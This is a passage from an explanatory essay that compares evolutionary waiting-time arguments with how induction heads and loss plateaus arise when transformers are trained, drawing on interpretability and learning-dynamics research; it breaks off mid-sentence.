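Behe (2009) responded in *Best of Behe*, and in a letter to the journal *Genetics*, that a model may omit something important and that observations of real parasites are a better guide. He also stressed that a wait of more than 100 million years for two mutations in humans is itself a severe limit. He is right that observations can expose a bad model, but the figure of one in $10^{20}$ is a poor observation to rely on. It comes from a 2004 review by the malaria researcher Nicholas White, and The Panda's Thumb's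 *Science versus Intelligent Design* (2007) describes it as a rough guess. It is also not a mutation rate, because it counts only the times that resistance arose and spread far enough for doctors to notice, and a parasite with both mutations could easily have died out before then.

We also can't apply a count of parasites directly to mammals, because the number of births needed varies with population size, even when the mutations and their effects are the same. In the worked example, an average of $10^{13}$ individuals live and die before the feature appears in a population of one million, and about $10^{14}$ in a population of ten billion.

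### One exact combination or any useful one

People who agree on the formulas could still disagree about how many combinations of mutations would work. Durrett and Schmidt's waits are for a mutation pair specified in advance. In an earlier paper, *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* (2007), they calculated how long a particular eight-letter sequence would take to appear in a stretch of 1,000 letters of human DNA. If all eight letters had to match and the population did not already have a sequence with seven matches, the average wait was 650 million years. If seven matches were enough, it was about 60,000 years, less than a ten-thousandth as long.

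In *The waiting time problem in a model hominin population*, Sanford and colleagues (2015) object that Durrett and Schmidt's short waits come from such relaxed targets, and that Durrett and Schmidt's calculated wait for an exact match is still 650 million years. Both points are true, but neither shows which target is realistic. Durrett and Schmidt relaxed theirs because transcription factors bind to imperfect matches.

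Chloroquine resistance also seems to evolve by more than one route. Kenneth Miller, in a review quoted in Freethought Blogs' *quote mined by casey luskin* (2014), notes that some resistant strains lack one of the two changes that Behe considered essential. He criticises Behe for treating the mutations as independent events, which leaves out any selection that acts between one mutation and the next.

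The wait depends heavily on how many pairs of mutations would work. In the worked example, one pair with a harmless intermediate took 10 million generations. If ten pairs with no mutations in common would each work equally well, the first to succeed would take about 1 million. If the ten pairs shared a first mutation, the wait would fall only to about 3 million, because the rate then rises with the square root of the number of possible second mutations. When the shared first mutation is clearly harmful, having ten possible second mutations rather than one again makes the wait ten times shorter.

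A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single-letter changes but about 4.5 million possible pairs of changes at different positions. Even if only one pair in a million were useful, there would be four or five to find. Weissman and colleagues suggest that because there are so many pairs, evolution could sometimes find useful pairs faster than useful single mutations, especially when a population has few single improvements left. They add that biologists know very little about what fraction of pairs are useful.

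In Avida, the researchers rewarded any program that gave the right output, so programs could reach EQU in many ways. If they had rewarded only the exact 35 instructions that the first population came to depend on, the other 22 successful populations would almost certainly have counted as failures.

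## Induction heads and their sudden appearance in training

In Avida, a program could be one mutation away from performing EQU and still not perform it. Some abilities of neural networks also appear late and quickly, even though gradient descent doesn't depend on mutations. The standard example is *in-context learning*, which means using information in the prompt to make predictions without changing the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced most of it in small language models to a circuit of two attention heads.

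### How two heads continue a phrase

Suppose a model has read the tokens "red fox saw a red" and has to predict the next one. The last time "red" occurred, "fox" came next, so "fox" is a reasonable guess. The *induction circuit* produces this guess in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The residual stream at "fox" now contains both "fox" and the information that "red" came before it.
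2. In a later layer, an *induction head* computes a query at the last "red" that matches any position whose preceding token was "red". The key at "fox" matches, so the head copies the value from that position, which raises the probability of "fox".

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Does the key match the query at position 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | Nothing useful | No |
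| 2 | fox | "red" came before | Yes |
| 3 | saw | "fox" came before | No |
| 4 | a | "saw" came before | No |
| 5 | red | "a" came before | No |

If the matching key scores 5 and the other four score 0, about 97% of what the induction head copies comes from "fox". These two steps don't depend on any facts about foxes, so they would also complete a pair of nonsense words that had never occurred in training.

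Without the first head, the second cannot find position 2. An attention score depends only on the residual streams at two positions, and the stream at "fox" would contain nothing about "red", so the key there would be the same if the text had begun with "blue fox". A single head could still find the earlier "red", because the two tokens are identical, but it would copy "red" instead of the word after it.

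In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) looked for this connection in the weights of two trained models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-410m. For each of six induction heads, Li compared what the head's attention responds to with what each head in the earlier layers writes. The known previous-token head was the best match all six times, among 60 to 176 candidates.

In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another two-head circuit, in which the earlier head finds the previous "red" and copies its *position*, and the later head attends to the next position. This version also needs two heads in the right order.

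### Why one layer is not enough

Heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so a one-layer model can't build either version of the circuit. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that such a model would have to be very large to solve the task in some other way.

Their proof turns the task into a problem about sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ binary digits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least $k$ bits. The proof then puts her digits into a text, with a marker from Bob before each one. Bob's markers are all 0 except for a question mark before the digit he wants, and the text ends with another question mark. The correct continuation is the digit that followed the first question mark.

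In a single layer, each token contributes separately to a head's weighted sum. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her digits and send Bob only the totals, and he can add the rest and get the answer. If a small one-layer model could do the task, Bob could recover any of the $k$ digits from these few totals, which is impossible.

Sanford and colleagues measure a model's size by multiplying the number of heads, the length of the lists of numbers and the bits used for each number. With one layer, this product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, but with two layers it only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the one-layer minimum by a thousand but only about doubles the size a two-layer model needs.

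The theorem concerns what a network can compute, not what it will learn in training, and it allows a sufficiently large one-layer model to succeed. But Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in an ordinary one-layer model.

### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points in training. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward networks, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To identify induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the second copy, it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy and made the model more likely to predict that token. Since the tokens were random, knowledge of ordinary language couldn't help the model predict them.

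They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period, except in the one-layer model, where neither change happened.

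The loss curve also had a bump. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, but here it briefly fell faster again, the only place in the curve where it did. The curve averages over so many tokens that most new abilities would not show up in it.

The changes in individual predictions are what we would expect from induction. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

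A common cause is still possible, because the models that shared a dataset also read the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues found nothing in the training schedule that would explain the timing of the change, although in the small models the step size was still increasing during the first part of it.

The score is also a limited measure of ability. It was about 0.4 for every model that had gone through the change, from two layers to 40. The large models predicted better throughout the text, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score doesn't cover those tokens.

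### What the experiments showed about cause

The strongest evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning comes from ablation. In small models without feed-forward networks, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, because damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for in-context learning to contribute.

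These ablations removed a head's contribution to the output but left the attention of later heads unchanged. They are therefore a good test of the induction head but a poor test of the previous-token head, which helps the circuit by changing where the induction head attends.

In a comment published with the study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a more useful test of the previous-token head, the induction head's partner. Redwood's researchers replaced the previous-token head's attention with a fixed rule, "always attend to the token before". This recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head, so the head did almost exactly what its name suggests. A simple rule for the induction head recovered only about 65%, and letting the rule also match two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which suggests that the induction head did more than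 the simple rule describes.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture, by mixing into the key at each position $j$ the key from the position before:

$$k'_j = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training determined the proportion $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this change, the key at "fox" can include "red", so a single head can find the right position without a second head. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. The change supplies the previous-token head's contribution from the start, and the rest of the circuit then forms sooner. Researchers have since tested this more directly by clamping, which fixes one component in its finished form throughout training.

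For large models, the evidence was much weaker. Olsson and colleagues rated it as follows:

| Models | That induction heads contribute to in-context learning | That they account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward networks | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, from correlation and mechanism | Medium, from correlation |

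Olsson et al. did no ablations on the large models and had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each. In the largest model, they found heads that passed the test on random tokens and also did more abstract work, including one that matched words across English, French and German. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them. Other pairs of heads may form at the same time and account for more of it.

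The answer also depends on what counts as in-context learning. Lower loss late in a text is a much broader measure than learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. According to Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that learning from a few examples relies on a different set of heads from induction heads.

### Changing how the circuit forms

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, ablating heads in a finished model doesn't show that the ability developed *because* the circuit formed.

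Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training sample contributed to particular heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models on altered data. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had no such effect. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads.

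This is better evidence than a coincidence in time, but the influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless repeated characters. Text like that might also improve in-context learning through other circuits.

The experiment also showed that the circuit doesn't depend on a few special examples. Models trained with or without the influential samples eventually reached similar induction scores. Even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples, the scores rose noticeably.

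*What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares new models with models that inherited weights from earlier training. A model with weights from training on English formed induction heads before the new model did. During the period when only it had them, its perplexity (a measure of error derived from the loss) was up to about 30% better. The lead shrank as the new model formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words into training. Induction heads don't explain every early advantage, because weights from training on an artificial bracket language gave a lead of about 15% before any of the models had induction heads.

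In the same work, across three runs of the ordinary model with different random seeds, 12 different heads became induction heads in at least one run, and none did in all three. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Training doesn't have to build the circuit from one particular pair, just as Avida didn't have to find one particular program for EQU.

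### When the circuit forms

The period that Olsson and colleagues reported, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, is not a constant of nature. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. If each update uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

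$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. The number of tokens is $U$ times $B$ times $C$, and the formula's predictions of it had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. The size of the model made no detectable difference.

Doubling the number of sequences per update makes the circuit begin to form earlier if we count updates (23% fewer), but later if we count tokens (55% more). For the Pythia models, which use 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens, before the circuit begins to form.

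In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) reported that induction heads appeared later in training in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu counted a head as a strong induction head if its attention to the right position was at least 50 times a baseline, and dated their appearance to the first checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) with three such heads.

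| Model | Training data | Last checkpoint before | First with three strong induction heads | First with half of all heads acting as attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 1.1 billion tokens | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 10 billion | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | DCLM | None available | 20 billion | 419 billion |

The circuit appears to form three or four times later on DCLM than on the Pile, but much of this difference could come from the spacing of the checkpoints. OLMoE's earliest checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its circuit may have formed long before then. In a separate check on Pythia 1B, Xu found a head at 125 times the baseline after only about 2.1 billion tokens, which fits the formula much better.

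OLMo is harder to reconcile with the formula. The model saw about 2 million tokens per update, so the formula predicts that induction heads should start forming before 1 billion tokens, yet Xu dates the first strong ones to about 10 billion. Part of the gap arises because the formula predicts when scores begin to rise, while Xu's date marks when they cross a high threshold. The training data, which the formula leaves out, may account for some of the rest.

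The last column of the table concerns *attention sinks*, heads that direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. In the two DCLM models, sinks reached half of all heads at points 11 and 21 times as far into training as the induction circuit's appearance, so they are a separate development. Xu's finding that sharpness depends on data and architecture is also about sinks. In OLMo, they went from 7% to 70% of heads between two neighbouring checkpoints, but they spread gradually in Pythia and in OLMoE, which had the same training data as OLMo but a different architecture.

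Xu trained each of these models only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. The induction circuit also kept changing after it first appeared. Of all the heads that were strong induction heads either at that point or at the end of training, only about a third were strong at both, which is relevant to how redundant the heads are.

### Repeated word pairs

An induction circuit is useful only if text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues distinguished two aspects of repetition. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same passage. *Reliability* is how often such a token is followed by a token that has followed it before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats, so the frequency is one third. Of those three, only the last "the" is followed by a word that has followed it before, so the reliability is also one third.

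Researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying the frequency and reliability of repeated pairs. Reliability mattered more. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, even though 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense for gradient descent, since a circuit that is right one time in ten gives the wrong answer much more often than it helps.

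Repetition also changed how suddenly the circuit appeared. When Aoyama and colleagues selected natural passages so that more of them contained repeated pairs, induction scores started rising at about the same point in training but rose more steeply. Shorter passages delayed the rise and made it more gradual, and no induction heads formed with passages of 16 tokens or fewer.

However, longer passages delayed the formation of induction heads in an artificial recall task studied by Zucchet and colleagues. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that in natural language, the benefits of more text per update and more repeated pairs outweigh the extra difficulty of searching a longer passage, but that in the recall task they don't.

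### What "phase change" means

Olsson and colleagues call the transition a *phase change* and compare it to melting ice. They mean that a model's behaviour and its internal parts change abruptly at the same time. In their small models, the change was sudden compared with the whole of training, but it still took roughly 2,000 updates, between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, and each update altered the weights only slightly.

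The loss had been falling all along as the models learned other things, and the new circuit made it fall faster for a while. A clearer plateau and drop can appear when a small model has only one task to learn. In a simplified model from *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), the loss drops as the three quantities that make up an induction circuit grow. A smooth average loss can also hide abrupt changes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which researchers saw sudden improvements in separate skills only when they split the loss by type of example.

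Some abruptness can come from how researchers measure an ability. Accuracy counts a prediction only if the model ranks the right token first, so that token can move from 50,257th place to second without improving accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues also tracked the token's average rank and the attention of individual heads, and these changed abruptly too, slightly before accuracy did. The usual induction score can also miss the circuit's later development, because it doesn't detect heads that match related rather than identical text. An analysis in the Transformer Circuits Thread found such heads in later layers.

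A head can keep changing while its score stays flat. Between about 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, the outputs of Pythia 1B's strongest induction head became roughly ten times as varied, by a measure Xu calls the participation ratio. The head's attention to the right position was still below the baseline at the end of that period, but by 6 billion tokens it was 172 times the baseline. The participation ratio also rises in heads that specialise in other things, so the early change doesn't prove that this head was already becoming an induction head. But like the bacteria that couldn't yet eat citrate, it was changing long before a test could have detected the new ability.

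## Why parts learned together give a plateau and then a drop

Gradient descent changes the weights only slightly at each step, yet a network can go thousands of steps with little improvement and then improve quickly. This happens when several parts start weak and the output depends on their product. A short calculation shows why this happens and how gradient descent can build parts that are useless alone.

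### A product of weak parts

Take the earlier network whose output was $ab$, and let it have $k$ weights, or factors, instead of two. Its output is their product and the right answer is 1, so we can write the loss as

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - x_1x_2\cdots x_k)^2.$$

Gradient descent raises each factor at a rate equal to the remaining error times the product of all the *other* factors. If the factors all start at the same small value $e$, they stay equal, and each one grows at the rate

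$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{k-1}\,(1 - x^k).$$

Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so one unit of time is 100 steps when the step size is 0.01. The first term, $x^{k-1}$, is the combined strength of the other factors, and the second term is the remaining error.

With one factor, the first term is always 1. Growth is fastest at the beginning and slows as the error shrinks, so there is no plateau. With two factors, each grows at a rate of about $x$ while it is small, which is exponential growth. With three, the rate is about $x^2$, and growing from $e$ to $x$ takes about $1/e - 1/x$ units of time. With four, it takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}(1/e^2 - 1/x^2)$. Starting from $e = 0.01$ gives these times:

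| Number of factors | Growth rate of each factor at the start | Time for each factor to reach 0.5 | Time for the output to go from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 98 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 5,000 | 1.8 |

Extra factors make the wait far longer but hardly change how long the improvement itself takes. With four factors, the improvement looks sudden mainly because it takes up less than a thousandth of the graph.

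The factors grow throughout the plateau. After 50 units of time, each factor in a three-factor network has doubled to 0.02 and is growing four times as fast as at the start. But the loss has fallen only from 0.499999 to 0.499992, a change too small to see on a loss curve.

The wait also depends on how weak the factors are initially. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds only 2.3 units to the wait for two factors, but makes it ten times longer for three and a hundred times longer for four. Four factors that start at 0.1 need only 48 units.

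Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived this model from *deep linear networks* in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), before transformers existed. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix. Several layers can't compute anything that one couldn't, but they learn differently because their weights multiply each other. From suitable starting weights, the network behaves like a collection of separate product models, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. With two layers of weights, a pattern half as strong takes about twice as long to learn, so the network can go through several plateaus and drops as it learns one pattern after another.

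Saxe and colleagues also found that depth doesn't have to cause a long delay. If the product of all the layers starts out reasonably strong, even an extremely deep network needs only a limited number of extra steps. When they trained linear networks with up to 100 layers to recognise handwritten digits, the learning time stopped growing beyond a certain depth.

Real networks are not linear, but Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that a similar rule holds for a class of networks with smooth nonlinear units. If $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others start at ordinary strength, the time the network takes to leave the first plateau grows as follows:

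- With one weak layer, it does not depend on $\varepsilon$.
- With two, it grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.
- With three or more, it grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^{\,r-2}$.

The total number of layers affects only the constant factor. The proof doesn't cover transformers, and it requires the right answers to have some linear correlation with the inputs. Still, it suggests that a circuit with ten necessary parts could form without a long plateau if eight or nine of them were already working for other reasons.

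### Why a saddle is not a fitness valley

Training never gets going if it begins at the point where every factor is zero. This is a *saddle point*, meaning that the loss falls in some directions from it and rises in others. In the network with two factors, moving both from 0 to a small value $h$ lowers the loss by about $h^2$. Moving one to $h$ and the other to $-h$ raises it by about $h^2$, and moving only one leaves it unchanged.

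With three factors, moving all of them to $h$ lowers the loss by about $h^3$, which is a millionth when $h$ is 0.01. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) makes the same distinction for whole networks. The loss surface at the saddle curves downwards in some directions when the network has two layers, but it is much flatter when there are more, so training takes longer to leave the saddle.

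Training normally starts near the saddle rather than exactly on it, because the starting weights are small random numbers. From there the loss falls continuously if the steps are small enough. If two factors start with opposite signs, the weaker one shrinks to zero, changes sign and then grows, and the loss falls throughout.

To cross a fitness valley, by contrast, a population has to pass through a stage that is less fit than where it began. Even when the first of two necessary mutations is harmless, the wait for the second depends on chance, whereas the wait in the product model depends only on the starting weights.

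The puzzle about parts A and B assumed that an organism either has a part or lacks it. But a network can have both parts at 1% of their final strength. Together they then produce 0.01% of the final output, which is slightly better than nothing, and gradient descent strengthens both in the same step. Selection can also improve parts that work weakly, as it did with the first citrate-eating bacteria, but in a small population, chance can easily outweigh an advantage of 0.01%. Gradient descent follows a slope however slight, although in practice it estimates slopes from small samples of data, and noise can obscure a very slight one for a while.

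In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, every point where training could stop is either a saddle or a best possible solution. Networks in general have no such guarantee, so none of this rules out valleys in them.

### Parts with many numbers

The parts of a real network are matrices rather than single numbers. Suppose the network has to learn a 100-by-100 table in which each entry comes from multiplying a number for its row by a number for its column, as in a multiplication table. Such a table has *rank* 1. The network has to learn a list of 100 row numbers and a list of 100 column numbers, and neither list is useful without the other.

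In 100 dimensions, a random list is nearly at right angles to the correct one, so only a small component of it points in the right direction. At first, the components that point in wrong directions shrink, which lowers the loss a little. Meanwhile, the correct components of the two lists strengthen each other, slowly and then faster, so the loss levels off and then falls again.

A table of higher rank is a sum of several such tables, and the network learns several pairs of lists. Each list then has more targets that it might start near, so its plateau tends to be shorter. Different lists also reach their targets at different times, which smooths the overall curve. Simulations with lists of 100 numbers still had a long plateau at rank 10, but none at rank 100, the highest possible. The plateau returned at rank 100 when the simulation used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts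 the step size for each weight. We therefore can't predict from rank alone whether a real network will have a plateau.

An attention head has four matrices, for its queries, keys, values and output, and it works well only if all four are roughly right. A simplified head without the softmax (the step that turns attention scores into proportions) also goes through a plateau and then a sudden drop in loss. Early in training, the slope for one matrix can point the wrong way, because it is multiplied by a measure of how well the other matrices fit, which can be negative. But reversing the signs of two of the matrices leaves the head's behaviour unchanged, so there are many equally good solutions, and one is probably close to the current weights.

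Because of the softmax, a head whose scores are all zero spreads its attention evenly over the text instead of passing on nothing. This lets the simplified induction circuit in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* learn even though it starts with every weight at zero, where the product model would be stuck. The three quantities the circuit needs always emerge in the same order.

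### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for this kind of interaction in a small transformer. They started from a version of the model above with three lists of numbers instead of two. When they fixed one list at its final value throughout training, the model learned faster but still went through a plateau and a drop. When they fixed two, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly and exponentially. In the product model with single numbers, fixing one of three factors at 1 likewise cuts the wait from 98 to 4.1, and fixing two cuts it to 0.7.

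Their transformer had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward networks. Each training example consisted of two labelled images and a third image that matched one of them. The network had to give the label of the third image. The images were 50 handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, and there were five possible labels. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random in every example, the network couldn't memorise which label belonged to which character. It had to find the matching image and copy its label, which is what an induction circuit does.

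The network soon reached a plateau at 50% accuracy. Guessing among all five labels would have given 20%, so the network had learned to choose one of the two labels in the example but not to tell which one was correct. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also did well on characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training.

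To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the transformer throughout training. Copying finished weights into a new network was unreliable. A finished first layer helped much more if it came from a network with the same starting weights as the new one. The same information can occupy different directions in the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn where to read it. The researchers therefore clamped activity instead of weights, for example by forcing a head to attend to the right token.

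They ran these experiments with a single head active in the second layer:

| What the researchers clamped | What the network still had to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a phase change of about 200,000 iterations |
| The attention of one first-layer head to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer computation | Matching, and copying to the output | A sharper phase change of about 75,000 iterations |
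| Copying to the output | The first layer, and matching | A short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer, and copying to the output | Matching | A nearly exponential curve |
| The whole match operation, including the first layer | Copying to the output | A smooth exponential curve |

The researchers used these results to divide the circuit into three *subcircuits*. The first attends to the previous token and copies its content forward. The second matches the current token against those copies, and the third copies the chosen label to the output. Earlier work had focused on the first two and mostly assumed that copying to the output was easy.

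The loss had a plateau and a phase change when two or three subcircuits remained to be learned, but it fell more or less smoothly when only one remained. This is good evidence that the plateau comes from parts that have to be learned together. Watching the parts during ordinary training would not have shown this. When Singh and colleagues measured progress that way, even copying to the output seemed to appear in a sudden jump, because it depended on the other parts.

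The timing fits the product model less well. In that model, fixing one of three equal factors greatly shortens the wait but barely changes how long the improvement takes. In the transformer, clamping the first layer cut the length of the phase change by more than half. The first layer may have learned more slowly than the other parts, whereas in the product model all parts learn at the same speed. The clamp also made the task somewhat easier, because it kept the first layer's output separate from the original tokens instead of adding the two together.

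The researchers also tested partly finished parts by clamping one head's attention at different strengths, from entirely on the correct label to equally divided between the correct and wrong labels. As the attention became less accurate, the network's smooth learning slowed, and when attention was equally divided, the usual plateau returned. We would expect this if how fast one part learns depends on how well the others work. When the head attended only to the wrong label, the network again learned smoothly, by copying both labels and then subtracting the wrong one, much as two negative factors have a positive product.

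The subcircuits are also sensitive to different kinds of difficulty. Using more characters delayed matching but not copying to the output, while using more labels had the reverse effect. Either change delayed the full circuit. Matching probably takes longer to learn because the network has to tell more characters apart, and copying because it has to reproduce more labels accurately. The main clamping results held for five sets of starting weights, but the effect of extra labels was less consistent. Networks with 15 labels sometimes learned as quickly as networks with 10.

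In other tasks, one part can account for most of the delay. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. When they gave a new network the finished attention pattern and trained the remaining layers from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Giving it the finished feed-forward network, or the components that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers, made little difference. In a product of equal factors, by contrast, fixing any one factor would help as much as fixing any other.

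Gopalani and Hu also saw attention improve during the plateau. Between about steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly fell, but the share of attention on the right positions clearly rose. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten from the start of training made the network learn faster, and halving it lengthened the plateau.

### Whether this is a phase transition

Physicists use "phase transition" more strictly than Olsson and colleagues use "phase change". They mean a change in some property of a system that becomes perfectly sharp as the system becomes infinitely large. In a *first-order* transition, such as melting, the property jumps. In a *second-order* transition, it changes continuously from zero, starting at a definite point. A change that is fast but remains smooth is a *crossover*.

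The product model has no transition of this kind during training, because its loss is a smooth function of time. Smaller starting factors make the plateau longer, so the drop looks more like a vertical step on a graph rescaled to fit, but it still takes about two units of time.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, found phase transitions in the strict sense, but ones that occur as the amount of training data varies rather than over training time. They studied a single attention head that has to copy the previous token, which is the first half of an induction circuit. Their Bayesian theory calculates which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a prior preference for small weights, rather than following training step by step.

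The kind of transition depended on how the head turns scores into attention. With the usual softmax, the most probable pattern jumped from nearly even attention to copying at about 300 training sequences, a first-order transition. With *linear attention*, which uses the scores directly, a second-order transition from no useful attention to even attention over the whole text came first. Copying then developed through a smooth crossover as the data increased. Results from networks trained on datasets of different sizes agreed closely with the theory. For softmax attention and long sequences of length $L$, the amount of data required for copying grows roughly as $L(\ln L)^2$.

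The theory describes where training is likely to end up for a fixed dataset, not what the weights look like partway through a run. A language model usually sees new text at every step, so its data and training time grow together. The theory therefore does not show that the bump in Olsson and colleagues' loss curves was a phase transition. It also covers only one layer, and its transition is perfectly sharp only in an idealised limit.

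For the same reason, we should be careful with Lavie and colleagues' conclusion that softmax attention starts to copy without warning. They mean that networks trained on slightly too little data show no sign of the jump that comes with more data. A single network may still show signs of progress during training, as the attention in Gopalani and Hu's experiments did.

The first-order transition involves something like a valley. Just before the jump, spreading attention evenly and copying are both locally stable solutions, with less probable attention patterns between them. But this landscape describes attention patterns, whereas gradient descent moves through the far more numerous weights. All the softmax networks in the experiments reached the best solution according to the theory, so the apparent valley did not stop them.

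## Where the first useful gradient comes from

The product model shows how weak parts strengthen one another, but it assumes that weak parts already exist. It isn't obvious what a weak part of an induction circuit would be.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) raise this problem in an appendix to *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, their study of how small transformers learn modular addition. They argue that each step of an algorithm makes sense only if the other steps are there, whereas gradient descent has to follow a smooth slope. While neither head of an induction circuit exists, no gradient should favour either one, so gradient descent should never find the circuit, but in practice it repeatedly does.

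### Three explanations and a test

Nanda and colleagues consider three explanations. One draws on the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that a large network with random weights already contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task by itself. On this view, an untrained network contains rough fragments of many circuits. Gradients for a useful fragment consistently point in one direction, even if they are weak, so training gradually strengthens it, while gradients for a useless fragment vary from example to example and cancel out.

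Another possibility is that the weights follow a random walk until two half-formed heads happen to fit together, and gradient descent then completes them. The remaining possibility is the usual explanation for the eye, in which a light-sensitive membrane was useful by itself and later parts, such as the lens, came to depend on it.

The eye-like route is available if a previous-token head is useful alone. In ordinary text the head can be, because "a" is a much better guess after "upon" if the word before "upon" was "once". Nanda and colleagues therefore studied a task in which the head isn't useful alone. They trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks on random tokens that were independent except that one stretch occurred twice, as in 4 7 1 6 2 9 7 1 6 5. Knowing that 7 came before 1 doesn't help to predict what comes after 1, so a previous-token head can't lower the loss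 by itself. The circuit still formed, with a sharp drop in the loss.

This result shows that a circuit can form even when no previous-token head was useful beforehand. Language models may still start with a useful previous-token head, because such a head lowers the loss on their training text.

Nanda and colleagues also doubt that a random walk could be enough, because an induction circuit is complicated and only a tiny fraction of possible weights would produce one. They favour the lottery ticket explanation, and point out that a head that attends equally to all earlier tokens passes on a little information about the previous token, which is one of them. An induction head could make some use of that information.

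### What an untrained head already does

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* turns this idea into a calculation. The task is to read $N$ item-label pairs and then give the label of an item repeated at the end. With three pairs, the text might be "fox 3 elk 2 owl 7 owl", and the answer is 7.

The simplified network needs three abilities to solve this with an induction circuit, and the analysis gives each of them a single adjustable number:

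- *Previous-token attention* ($\alpha$) makes each label attend to the item before it.
- *Matching* ($\beta$) makes the final "owl" attend to the label that has picked up "owl".
- *Output copying* ($\gamma$) turns whatever the final position has picked up into the network's answer.

All three numbers start at zero, but the softmax still spreads attention evenly, so the untrained network already moves information between positions. In the example, the position of "7" receives an equal mixture of the five tokens before it, one of which is "owl". The final position receives an equal mixture of all six tokens before it, one of which is "7". Both positions therefore have the information they need before training starts, although it is heavily diluted.

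For $N$ pairs, let $p$ be the share of attention that the last label gives to its own item, and let $q$ be the share that the final position gives to the correct label. Then

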